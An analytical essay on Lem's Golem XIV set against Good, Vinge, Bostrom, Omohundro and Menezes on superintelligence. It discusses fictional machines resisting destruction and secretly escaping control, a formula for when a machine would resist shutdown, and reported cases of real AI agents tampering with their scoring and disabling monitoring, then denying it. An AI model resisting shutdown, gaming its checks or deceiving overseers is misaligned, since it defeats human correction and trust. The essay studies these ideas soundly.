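Honest Annie no longer needs electricity. Golem tells its audience that she releases nuclear energy by thinking and could do so on a large scale at a great distance, although their physics forbids it. The audience wonders why neither machine puts the world in order, and Golem answers as if to a child.

If Golem made every atomic weapon harmless, people would go back to fighting with older ones. If it took those away too, someone would make what Golem calls telegenes, virus-like particles that people inhale without noticing and that alter the genes they pass on. Three generations later a nation might have few boys, or falling intelligence, and would not know that anyone had attacked it. The delay recalls the tooth medicine in *Summa*, except that here the harm is deliberate. To prevent such attacks, Golem would have to ban genetic engineering, then the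 next dangerous discovery, and eventually close every laboratory and police every basement. It concludes that the only way to save people is to change them.

The argument shows that no list of banned weapons would guarantee peace, but removing atomic weapons could still help, since a war with rifles kills fewer people than a war with hydrogen bombs. Golem treats a partial solution as no help at all. It gives a similar reason for refusing to plan wars, saying it refused because the strategy was futile and not because it loathed evil.

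### To the edge of a black hole

The last part of the lecture extends the ladder into space. A mind that has outgrown its planet might settle in a ring around a star, then become something like a small star itself. Eventually it would grow so dense that it would collapse into a black hole under its own gravity. Golem thinks such a mind might go there on purpose, though it doesn't know whether anything survives the passage. Physicists' theories break down inside a black hole, and by analogy with Gödel, Golem suspects that one can understand the universe fully only from outside.

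This also lets Golem explain why we receive no signals from other civilisations. They may have stopped signalling millions of years ago and now be busy with collapsing stars, which astronomers mistake for natural events. In *Summa* Lem had suggested that they seal themselves into artificial worlds. The absence of signals fits both ideas equally well, as well as a universe where nobody else exists.

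The critic Jerzy Jarzębski locates the religious element of Lem's thought in these passages. Owczarek reports his view that the whole cosmos becomes a field for technical operations, potentially full of a rational will. This makes Jarzębski uneasy, because technology need not work for human benefit and may undermine the features that set humanity apart from other species. He also describes reason as a lifebelt that evolution threw to its defective products. If so, reason that has left the body and keeps growing has lost its only purpose and would have to find another. Golem's curiosity is the only candidate in the book. Owczarek objects that some human mental powers work only through a body, so a mind without one might lose abilities as well as limits.

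### Flies

A colleague of Creve's writes the afterword in 2047, when Creve is dead and Golem has been silent for eighteen years. He describes a secret group called the Hussites, from "Humanity Salvation Squad", who wanted to destroy both machines. They planned to steer a truck full of dynamite by radio into the basement of the Institute. First the truck's brakes jammed, then the radio broke down, and then the two people in charge fell ill with meningitis. Their replacements suffered burns when a gas tank exploded, and at the next attempt the dynamite went off during loading and killed four Hussites.

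One of the leaders, a young physicist who had attended Golem's lectures, noticed that the accidents were growing more violent and happening farther and farther from the Institute. The group concluded that a machine was defending itself. They stopped using telephones and radio and spent almost a year building an atom bomb. They planned to send a letter threatening to blow up a city unless the government destroyed the machines, and then to explode the bomb in the Nevada desert at once to prove they meant it. Their driver was on the way there when he heard on the radio that Golem was dead.

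The narrator believes that Honest Annie caused the accidents. He says Golem would have stopped the Hussites so subtly that they would never have suspected anything. Annie took no interest in people and did not care whether the Hussites noticed. She dealt with them as a man deals with flies, chasing them off at first and swatting them when they came back. The narrator thinks that if the government had given in to the Hussites and attacked her, the result might have been catastrophic. Creve independently reached the same conclusion.

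He admits that his evidence is circumstantial. The FBI confirmed the fatal explosion, in an old repair shop seventy miles from the Institute, and the truck's long stop at a motel on the Nevada border. The rest seems to come from a member who betrayed the group to *Time* magazine. Amateurs who handle dynamite can blow themselves up by accident, but carelessness is a less likely explanation for two cases of meningitis on the night of an attack. If the narrator is right, Golem's promise that the machine would not defend itself was never true of Annie, and even Golem's admirer does not expect Golem would have kept it.

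He gives Golem a better character than Annie's, but not a human one. Golem considered violence senseless rather than immoral, like trying to make triangles match by force. He says he does not know whether minds move further from human morality as they become more powerful.

### Trap or tunnel

A few hours after lecture 43, at ten past two in the morning, Golem drew 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes, and Annie used 40 per cent more than usual. After that neither machine used any power, and Golem never spoke again. When the specialists got permission to examine the machines a month later, they found a worn-out contact and some weak radioactivity. Most of them thought the machines had caused the damage deliberately, so that nobody could revive them.

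The newspapers wrote of suicide. Some people said they had seen a glow rise from the roof, and others a craft landing on it. Television experts explained that Golem's mind had been decaying and that its talk of toposophy was the raving of a paranoid machine. The narrator rejects these stories but has no proof. He thinks the lecture was a farewell that he and Creve did not want to recognise. Golem had said that its cousin was preparing for a further journey. Golem itself could not grow any more on Earth, and it had decided that people would resist any help it gave them. It knew of the hatred around it, but he does not think the Hussites drove it away.

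He does not know whether the two machines survived the next zone. By Golem's own account, the people below could not expect to tell, because a mind in a zone of silence looks the same to them either way. The people at MIT therefore have no way to test the theory of the ladder, and the television experts' idea that the machine was paranoid is as hard to rule out as the idea that it travelled on. Years later the narrator goes back to the gallery above the pit. The panes are spotless, although nobody visits any more, and the light conductors, which used to flash by the billion, look like dirty ice. He starts to press the button on one of the information boards, loses his nerve and puts his hand in his pocket.

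## Good's ultraintelligent machine compared with Lem's amplifier

Golem outgrows its builders because it can redesign itself. English-language writers usually trace that idea to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked on German codes with Turing during the war. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He finished a draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so he and Lem were writing at almost the same time.

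Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

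The argument, which Gizmodo calls a "simple and elegant proof", has a gap. Even if each machine designs a better one, Good does not show how much better it will be. On a scale where the cleverest person scores 1 and the first machine 2, the next might score 2.5 and the one after that 2.75, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine would be better than its maker, but none would reach 3. People would still be behind, because the first machine surpasses them by definition, but there would be no explosion.

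The docility condition is also odd. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, so it has to cooperate before they know how to make it cooperate. They would also have to judge whether its advice was right.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, though he described his conclusions as mainly opinions. He expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980 and eventually to be about a million times faster than the brain. He also expected that by 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants.

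Good also thought the economics favoured an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Lem dismissed artificial people as unnecessary on similar grounds. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be a waste of money, but guessed that for twice the cost it could be ultraintelligent. Bowden's and Lem's objections applied only to machines that copy people, and Good argued that builders would have no reason to stop there.

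An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100,000 million to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or £10^17. He doubted that anybody would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, on one, so the investment would pay even if the chance of success were one in a billion. But Good admitted that the value might be negative, because the machine might make the human race redundant. If the possible loss is as large as the possible gain, the cost hardly matters, and the decision depends on which outcome is more likely. Good says very little about how to make the better one more likely.

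The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine.

### The machine Good proposed

Good offered no blueprint, but he expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that could use an ordinary computer and an information store. By his count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and great numbers of them work at once, so he thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well.

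Wiring so many units together would be difficult, so Good suggested giving each one a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. The machine would learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does. Each time a connection helped produce a result, it would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and long disuse would give it a small chance of weakening. Good wanted these chances to be small because the machine would be useless if its connections changed too fast.

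The machine would also have to handle ordinary language well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good argued that a mind saves space by remembering what sentences mean and forgetting their wording. If each idea can be expressed in a hundred sentences, a mind that stores meanings needs only one link between two ideas, instead of 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between their sentences.

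Good planned to use artificial neurons and reinforcement, and he expected the machine to write prose and poetry at high speed. Apart from the radios, his design was much closer to what engineers eventually built than Lem's ciliates and polymers were.

### Point by point

| | Good's machine (1965) | Lem's amplifier (1964) | Golem (1973, 1981) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people build it | To survive, and because it would be worth a fortune | Science is running out of scientists | Generals fear that a rival will have one |
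| What makes intelligence grow | Each machine designs a better one | Only the designer's skill | A network breeds machines, and Golem then rebuilds itself |
| Whether the builders understand it | Partly | No, they judge the results | Less and less |
| How fast it grows | Explosively, but Good gives no figures | It does not grow by itself | Sixty-five generations in about ten years |
| Who is in control | People, if it is docile | People, who set the problems | People, until it outwits them |
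| What it wants | Good hardly discusses this | Nothing | Knowledge |
| What the writer hopes to gain | Human survival and help with social problems | A way past the information barrier | A chance to say what he would not dare to say himself |

Good and Lem differ less than the table suggests about how much designers need to understand. Good believed that they needed to know more about the brain or about thought, and he spent most of his paper on a theory of how the brain recalls things. Lem thought they could do without such a theory. But Good also expected the network to learn what words mean without its builders having to solve that problem first, and he did not expect anybody to understand the later machines. Ultraintelligent machines would design all of these, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

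Good and Lem disagree more sharply about control. Good's condition is that the machine be docile, or willing to help, while Lem in 1964 was worried about machines that do harm without knowing it. The regulator that promotes the tooth medicine is docile, since it reports what it finds and lets the advisers stop it, so it would meet Good's condition and still damage the population. Golem is the opposite, since it knows what it is doing but isn't docile. A safe machine would have to be both willing and well informed, and neither writer discusses the two requirements together.

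Good had thought a little about the motives of such machines. In a 1959 lecture for IBM, he said the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that this would not stop progress, because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" with new equipment. Golem improves itself in roughly this way. In Lem's story, the Pentagon's engineers had also tried to follow Good's 1959 advice by building obedience into the structure of their machines, but it did not last.

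Good found these questions "very real and urgent" and thought it sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, whereas Lem complained that most science fiction was not serious. Unlike Good, Lem never thought that human survival depended on building a superintelligence early. He wanted help with science, but he wanted people to keep making the decisions. Both noticed that scrapping an old machine might be wrong if it could feel.

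### The loop that *Summa* lacks

*Summa* describes machines beyond the human level, such as the amplifier and the economic regulator, but none of them designs its successor. A person designs the amplifier, and the information farm breeds theories rather than minds.

The omission is clearest where Lem discusses an army of artificial scientists. He treats them as extra staff who would only postpone the information crisis, and does not consider that they might design cleverer artificial scientists, which is the possibility Good's argument starts from.

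Lem came close to Good's idea. In the passage on black boxes he asks whether engineers might imitate evolution by technical means, then writes that he has no ambition to fantasise about boxes "that would become creators of Technology". A machine that created technology would presumably create other machines, so he seems to have seen this possibility and decided not to pursue it.

Lem was stronger on the first step. He worried about how anyone could build something cleverer than himself, and he offered the black box as an answer. Good more or less took that step for granted, apart from his sketch of the network, but was stronger in his reasoning about the next one.

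The self-improvement loop appears in *Golem XIV*. The part published in 1973, eight years after Good's paper, already includes Creve's account of machines that breed inside a network and General Fuller's theory that a mind above a critical mass will perfect itself.

Good's machines design their successors deliberately, whereas Lem's network produces variants and keeps some of them, as evolution does. In lecture 43 Golem redesigns itself, but it has to gamble, because it cannot know whether it will come out of the zone of silence. If Golem is right, a machine can be far cleverer than its makers and still be unable to design a better mind safely, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong.

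### Vinge's singularity

Good had a name for the runaway growth, and Vernor Vinge later supplied one for what it would mean for human history. Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, the year after the complete *Golem XIV* appeared in Polish. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short piece published in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

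In the piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The word "singularity" already had two technical meanings, which Palm explains. In mathematics it can describe a quantity that grows beyond any limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. In astrophysics it is the infinitely dense centre of a black hole. Vinge's comparison relies mostly on nobody outside a black hole being able to see in.

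The novelist Vernor Vinge thought that nobody could write an intelligible story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war slowed progress. Lem wrote about such a future by having Golem simplify its thoughts for a human audience. When Golem moves on to a higher level, the narrator is left looking through clean windowpanes at a dead machine.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It might arise in computers, in large networks that "wake up", in people who merge closely with computers, or in human brains improved biologically. However it arose, it would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence.

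If the first machine takes two years to build its successor, and each later machine takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds four years however many generations there are. The times may not keep halving, though, because improvements may get harder to find. Vinge gives no such schedule, but he thought the human era might end within a month or two of the first such machine, or even a day or two.

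Vinge quotes Good's argument and says that Good did not follow it to its "most disturbing consequences". Vinge argues that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, and that locking it up would not work. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of their time. The prisoner could spend years composing helpful advice that would also happen to set him free. Golem is in much the same position. It thinks far faster than its makers, and it takes over its own construction without telling them.

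Vinge also distrusted built-in rules such as Asimov's, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the dangerous ones. Lem makes a similar point with his example of the kinder but less efficient steel mill. Vinge concluded that even governments in deadly fear of such machines would not stop progress towards them, because a ban only ensures that somebody else builds them first. In *Golem XIV* the Americans reason like this about a Soviet programme that may not exist.

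Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean making people cleverer with computers and networks, whereas Lem's intelligence amplifier is a separate machine that finds the answers itself. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Good's close partnerships between people and computers are nearer to Vinge's idea than to Lem's.

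Vinge, like Golem, thought a higher mind would differ from a human one in more than speed. He called a mind that only thinks faster "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a dog's brain running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Golem makes the same point with chimpanzees.

### What kind of singularity is Golem?

Two Polish philosophers have tried to fit Golem into these theories. Palm asks whether the future that Golem predicts for humanity would be a singularity, while Owczarek asks whether the machine itself would be one.

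Palm distinguishes three kinds of singularity. In the forecasting singularity, based on Vinge, people can no longer foresee or understand what higher minds do. In the convergent singularity, based on the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, human and machine intelligence merge and then spread until matter throughout the universe is doing intelligent work. In the existential singularity, based on Bostrom, the growth of superhuman intelligence threatens to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

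She applies these to Golem's fable of the crossroads and finds that the forecasting kind suits both roads best. People who accept a higher mind's care would receive results they cannot explain. If people rebuild themselves instead, those who have not yet changed will be unable to understand those who have. But this depends on circumstances that Golem doesn't mention. If everybody changed at once, for example, nobody would be left behind.

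This part of her reading fits the text well. She also points out that Golem has no good reason to treat the roads as alternatives, because a machine in charge of humanity could help people rise to its level. Golem partly admits this in lecture 43, when it concludes that the only way to save people is to change them.

Palm's case against the existential kind is weaker. She argues that Golem's roads involve no hostility towards people, and that those in a higher mind's care would still benefit from its knowledge. But Bostrom's definition does not require hostility, and it covers lasting damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction. Golem says that people who accept this care will be children who never grow up, which sounds very much like that kind of damage. On the other road, the answer depends on whether the rebuilt beings still count as human. Palm treats them as the same intelligent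 life in another form, whereas Golem says that natural man will perish.

Palm doubts that Golem is a superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including long-term strategy, persuasion and hacking, and Golem does not display them all because it is interested only in knowledge. Palm seems to confuse having an ability with using it. The army built Golem as a strategist, and by Fuller's account it got past every means of control.

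She is more convincing when she says that a superhuman intelligence can appear without causing a singularity, and that Golem's own story may be an example. In the afterword, set in 2047, motels, the FBI and *Time* magazine still exist. Good had predicted that an intelligence explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", but in Lem's book the explosion hardly affects anybody outside the Institute.

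This is a difficulty for Owczarek, who uses "singularity" mainly for machine superintelligence. She thinks Golem can be read as an unpredictable mind, an example of accelerating change and an intelligence explosion, and that the last is closest to Lem's own view. The history of the breeding programme supports her, as does Fuller's critical mass. The evidence for accelerating change is weak, because the computers develop quickly while society does not. Lecture 43 also complicates the explosion reading, since Golem describes an ascent with long silences and dead ends.

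Her comparison with Kurzweil is looser still. She writes that both he and Lem treat the mind as independent of the body. Golem wants to be free of bodies, but its thinking depends on its particular hardware, and it can't grow further on Earth partly because a larger mind would produce too much heat. In a passage Palm quotes, Kurzweil expects the world after the singularity to be "still human", whereas Golem tells people that they can follow it only by giving up their humanity.

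Owczarek describes Golem as unknowable to people, which is Vinge's idea. This is only partly true, because Golem lectures to visitors and answers questions. The description better fits Honest Annie, who stopped answering people and whom even Golem can barely understand.

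## Would an indifferent superintelligence be safe?

Irving Creve, the fictional editor of Golem's lectures, writes in the foreword that Golem takes no interest in applied science or power, and adds in brackets that humanity therefore need not fear a takeover by such machines. He is less worried than Good, who hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, or Vinge, who thought that nobody could keep it locked up.

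In this remark, Creve assumes that Golem is indifferent to people and that indifference is harmless. Since he writes about "such machines" and not only about Golem, he also needs a reason to expect other equally powerful minds to be like it.

### What Golem wants from people

An indifferent machine is one whose aims take no account of human concerns. The two men who worked most closely with Golem disagree about whether it is indifferent. Richard Popp, who later writes the afterword, thinks Golem has no interest in people because it knows it can learn nothing essential from them, and that it takes part in a discussion "only microscopically". Creve quotes this opinion in the foreword and rejects it. He thinks Golem is very interested in people as a species. It cares more about how they resemble one another than how they differ, which is probably why it has no regard for literature. Golem once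 declared that Dostoevsky's work came down to two rings of an algebra of conflict. Creve suggests that it may care about the structure of a tragic dilemma but not about the suffering.

Both men can point to evidence. An indicator in the conference room shows how much of Golem is taking part in a session, usually between a tenth and a hundredth. The low figure seems to favour Popp, although the visitors' instructions warn that the indicator measures physical activity and not the quality of Golem's thought. Creve can cite Golem's remark that its thoughts come back to it from human minds "usually to surprise me", which implies that it has something to learn from people. Golem also notices young scientists who combine several fields, and has predicted some of their achievements. It told a 22-year-old doctoral student that he would become a computer, which Creve takes as a compliment.

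The two men disagree less than they seem to, because someone can be interested in people without wishing them well. An entomologist may study ants all her life, keep a colony alive for years and still pin the best specimens to a board. Creve himself does not see Golem as a kindly guardian. He thinks the only trait it shares with people is curiosity, "cool, avid, intense, purely intellectual". He has noticed that it tries to ignore signs of affection and seems helpless when it meets them.

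Golem describes itself a little more warmly, saying that it grants people's harmless wishes. If it does, it gives some weight to human concerns and is not strictly indifferent. Popp seems to move toward a similar view. Writing twenty years after Creve's foreword, he suggests that Golem used its last lecture partly to let people know that they would not share the fate of troublesome flies. A machine with no interest in people would be unlikely to reassure them.

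The definition fits Honest Annie much better than Golem, since by Popp's account she ignores people until they disturb her. Any argument that indifference is safe therefore has to hold for Annie as well as for Golem.

### Would every great mind be indifferent?

Lem traced human motives to human origins. Fear, ambition and love helped animals to survive and breed, so a mind that arose in some other way need not have them. He reasoned similarly about alien minds. In a passage of *Summa* that Brown quotes, Lem suggests that there is intelligence in outer space but we will fail to see it because its behaviour "defies our expectations".

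Konior (2023) thinks the ocean in *Solaris*, which produces life with no apparent purpose, could be an archetype of inhuman intelligence, indifferent and foreign. She quotes the theorist Benjamin Bratton, who says such an alien "might be wise or cruel or unconcerned". Bratton's conclusion is more cautious than Lem's, and safer, because people cannot assume that a mind with truly foreign motives will ignore them.

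*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the same point in general terms. Its orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something that an agent wants for its own sake. The name comes from the axes of a graph, which are independent of each other. The best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (Menezes, 2016) describes an earlier version, attributed to Marvin Minsky, in which a machine given the task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it.

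The thesis seems plausible if we think of a mind as having one part that predicts the results of each action and another that ranks those results, because better predictions do not change the ranking. A machine that knew exactly how to make the most paperclips and how to cure the most patients would still need something else to decide which to do. In a real mind the two parts may be hard to separate, since people often change their values as they learn more.

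The orthogonality thesis, which holds that goals and intelligence can vary independently, supports Lem's view that a great mind need not want what people want. But it counts against the pattern in *Golem XIV*, where machines from different companies, some with quite different designs, lose interest in strategy, and those that still talk to people turn to philosophy. If the thesis is right, some very intelligent machines should have stayed interested in strategy.

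Golem says that an intelligence able to question its own basis "must go beyond itself", which would explain why the goals that the engineers implanted did not last. But a mind needs some standard by which to question a goal. A machine that cared only about paperclips could ask whether they were worth making, and by the only standard it had, they would be. People can doubt one of their aims because they have others to weigh it against. The Golems also had several aims, since their makers had told them to serve the national interest, the Constitution and the president. A clever machine might well notice that these conflict and drop one of them. That makes Professor Patch's warning about the axiological threshold more plausible, but it does not explain why the remaining goal should be curiosity.

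Bostrom's thesis covers only which minds are possible. Which of them people are likely to build depends on the method, and Lem's account of the method is inconsistent. Golem says that evolution could never have produced a mind like its own, which has to arise "at one go" from intelligent design. But in Creve's history, the engineers bred such minds in a network and kept the promising ones. If variants that kept themselves running tended to last longer, this process could have produced a survival instinct much as natural evolution did. Lem's reason for expecting machines without animal drives therefore applies rather badly to his own machine.

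### Power as a means

Creve's inference is unsound because a liking for power is not the only reason to seek it. People also want money, fuel and freedom of movement for the sake of other things. In *The basic AI drives*, the American computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argues that most advanced machines would likewise try to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their goals were.

Omohundro likes to use a chess robot as an example. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he points out that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. He writes that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, while some very clever adults still argue against it. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot also wants computing power for its calculations and money for chess books and tutors. It might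 protect itself by spreading copies over many places, but it would still want to save the original, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of theirs.

Sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost everything. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

A small sum shows what difference indifference makes. Let V be the value, by the machine's own standards, of what it will achieve if it stays on. Let d be the amount by which resisting lowers the chance that somebody switches it off. Resisting costs the machine c in effort and risk. It also does harm h to people, and w is the weight that the machine gives to such harm. The machine has a reason to resist when

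d × V > c + w × h.

For an indifferent machine w is 0, so the harm drops out of the sum. If V is 100 and c is 1, the machine will resist whenever doing so lowers the chance of a switch-off by more than one percentage point, whether the harm is 10 or 10 million. If w is 0.1 and the harm is 1,000, the right-hand side becomes 101 and the machine never resists, because d cannot be more than 1. A little good will can therefore prevent resistance, but it may not be enough if the machine has much more to lose. With V at 10,000, the same machine would resist for any improvement of more than about one percentage point.

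The sum gives the machine a reason to resist, but other reasons can outweigh it. When a machine is weak, c is high because people can punish it, so it will often do better to cooperate. The chess robot, for example, could earn its money honestly. But c falls as the machine grows stronger. Omohundro treats these drives as a problem that designers can work on, and he had expected his audiences to start doing so.

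Golem's curiosity has no natural end, so it is the sort of goal that makes V large. Golem also seems to be gathering resources. It says that it needs a shield against cosmic radiation and specifies the materials, and MIT replaces the roof over it with a dome. The specialists guess that the empty space under the dome is room for Golem to grow without their help. Golem gets all this by asking, and Popp thinks the money came easily because the Pentagon still hoped that the machine would be useful. Golem also calls itself a parasite on its hosts' electricity account, and this dependence gives it a practical reason to stay on good terms with them. Annie doesn't need their electricity, so she has no such reason.

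Lem avoids the worst of this problem by having great minds leave their planet once they outgrow it, but Golem does not explain why a mind that needs an ocean to cool it would leave before using the ocean.

### A mind that wants only to think

Creve could reply that a chess robot is a poor model for Golem, which says that it and Annie "accomplish our research within ourselves". A mind that wants only to think has no use for territory or obedient subjects, so it has little to compete with people for.

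This is a good reply to the argument about resources, at least for a mind whose needs stay modest. A machine that wanted to prove ten theorems would not need the solar system, though it might keep using resources to check its proofs. But even a mind that wants only to think needs working hardware, so it would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to destroy that hardware. Annie wanted nothing from the Hussites and did not even use the public electricity supply. If Popp is right, four of them still died because they wanted to destroy her.

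Indifference may even make such attacks more likely. Golem takes care not to say more than its listeners can follow, and after its first months at MIT it stopped humiliating famous scholars in public. Both require it to think about people. A machine that never thought about people would not notice that it was frightening them until they attacked.

### Would it do anything at all?

Menezes thinks a superintelligence designed by people would eventually stop doing anything. His argument is about its utility function, which gives each outcome a score that the machine tries to maximise.

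Menezes gives the example of a puzzle in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a grid of nine squares until they are in order. The machine scores 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses one point per move, so solving the puzzle in two moves scores 98. Menezes then lets the machine change the scoring rule so that every arrangement of the tiles scores infinity. No score could be higher, so the machine has no reason to move the tiles. He thinks the builders cannot prevent this, because a superintelligence can by definition get around any barrier a human designer can think of.

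The argument depends on which rule the machine uses to judge the change. By the original rule, changing the rule takes a step and leaves the tiles in disorder, so it scores −1, against 98 for solving the puzzle. It scores infinity only by the new rule. A machine that wants the tiles in order will therefore leave its rule alone, while one that wants a high score by any means will change the rule as soon as it can. Omohundro thinks almost all systems will protect their utility functions, though he discusses some exceptions that will want to change them. Menezes's conclusion seems to hold only for exceptions.

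Golem describes this kind of short cut in lecture 43. It says the mind of a mystic or a drug addict can short-circuit and mistake a dazzling sensation for the essence of things, and it calls this a trap. Golem wants to understand the world, not merely feel that it has understood it.

Even if Menezes is right, people would not be safe at first. Until the machine is clever enough to get past its safeguards, a point he calls the protection limit, it will pursue its original goal with all the usual dangers. Better safeguards raise the limit, which prolongs the dangerous period and gives the machine more time to set off an evolutionary process of its own. Menezes thinks such evolution would be worse, because it favors whatever persists. A superintelligence that evolved would put its own persistence above everything else and might replace humans as the dominant intelligence.

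A machine about to give itself a perfect score might also want to prevent anyone from resetting it, which would put the people who could do so in its way. Menezes does not consider this possibility, but Lem's ending fits it oddly well. An inert machine would look from outside just like the silent Golem. The two machines apparently damaged themselves, which would make sense if they wanted to be left in peace but would be pointless if they were already satisfied with everything.

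Golem is hard to place in Menezes's division. The network bred it, which suggests a drive to persist, but its breeders also wanted it to solve problems for them, and Menezes admits that such cases are less clear. Golem risked its existence in a zone of silence to understand more, which would be surprising in a mind that cared above all about surviving.

### What Golem hid

Golem secretly took over its own construction. Omohundro's argument predicts such secrecy from a machine whose owners would oppose its aims, even if the machine bears them no malice. Creve may be right that Golem never cared for power, but it took control of its construction because the Pentagon would not have let it spend its time on philosophy.

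The secrecy also weakens Creve's evidence. He knows Golem mainly from its conversation, and he reports that it can model a person's mind and predict what that person will think and say a good while later. A machine that can do this and has hidden things before could appear unworldly whether or not it was. Creve was also fond of Golem, and Popp admits that he and Creve thought of themselves as the elect.

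Golem's conduct gives Creve's side some support, however. Once Golem could get past every control, it had much less reason to pretend, and in six years at MIT, with a connection to the federal computer network, it did no known harm. This is better evidence than anything it said about itself. But Golem explains its restraint by saying that force would be futile, and it might act differently if it ever calculated that force would work. When it explains why it does not interfere in human affairs, it refuses to answer for Annie, saying that it is not her press secretary.

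Some of today's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have also hidden their actions and got round controls. In safety tests, some have tampered with the code that scored their work, and some have tried to switch off their monitoring and then denied it.

These cases show that a machine can bypass its controls without any apparent wish for power or hatred of people, as Omohundro predicts. Trying to finish a job or earn a good score may be enough. The agents that tampered with their scoring also did something close to what Menezes expects, though only for a single task.

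Such behaviour tells us much less about a mind like Golem's. People had given these agents their tasks, whereas Golem chooses its own. An agent that goes too far in carrying out an assigned task does not show what a machine would do without one. The agents were also not far above human ability, so people could investigate them afterwards and make a reasonable guess at their motives. Nobody at MIT could do that with Golem. Even Creve and Popp, who knew it best, sat through its last lecture without realising that it was saying goodbye.

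## How Lem's ideas travelled, and whether he was an independent precursor

*Summa Technologiae* came out in 1964 and Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, but the publication dates don't settle who came first. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay (1986), in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, that he wrote the book in 1962 and 1963 and then waited for the Polish printers, who were "slow as molasses". Good was drafting and revising his paper at about the same time, so neither could have read the other.

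Lem was recalling events from more than twenty years before, but the notes in his book roughly fit his dates. They cite two 1963 issues of the Soviet science magazine *Priroda*, the later from November, so he seems to have kept adding to the text until the end of that year.

As one would expect, Good's references do not include Lem. Vinge's 1993 paper doesn't cite him either, which is more interesting because *Golem XIV* had been available in English for eight years by then. Vinge's list does include a work of foreign fiction, *The Tale of the Big Computer*, the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén's story about computers taking over. Writers don't list everything they have read, so the dates are better evidence of independence than the missing name. Vinge was already talking about a singularity in 1982, when English readers could not yet buy either of Lem's books on the subject.

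There is no sign that Good influenced Lem. Lem's notes to the chapter on thinking machines in the 1974 edition of *Summa* include an article from 1966 but do not mention Good. *Golem XIV* is harder to judge. Its machines improve themselves as Good's do, Good's paper had been in print for eight years when the first part appeared, and Lem read English. But nobody has shown that he saw the paper, and the book, a mock edition of imaginary lectures, does not list his real sources.

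### The same shelf of books

Even if Lem worked independently of Good, he depended on books that Good's generation had read. His notes to the chapter on thinking machines cite five English-language authors (Ashby, Wiener, Taube, Price and the English cyberneticist Gordon Pask) and four articles or issues of Soviet journals. Lem's intelligence amplifier comes from Ashby, his warning about unforeseen harm from Wiener, and his self-governing steel mill from Beer.

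Lem took his test for thinking machines from Turing's 1950 paper, and he may also have taken its comparison of a mind to an atomic pile, which has to reach a certain size before it can sustain a chain reaction. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical", since an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether anyone could make a supercritical machine. General Fuller, in the introduction to *Golem XIV*, uses the same comparison to explain the birth of a self-improving machine. He goes further than Turing, because his chain reaction improves the mind itself instead of only filling it with ideas. But the comparison was 23 years old by then, and Good, who had worked with Turing, could easily have known it too.

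Fiction was another common source. Lem told Csicsery-Ronay that the English novelist Olaf Stapledon was one of a select group of "true eye-openers", although he found many literary flaws in his work. In Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), a future human species breeds giant artificial brains to think for it. The brains subdue their makers, discover the limits of their own kind of mind, and design a better species to replace themselves. This closely resembles the story of a machine that outgrows its builders and then has to get past its own limits. Vinge also lists a book by Stapledon in his references.

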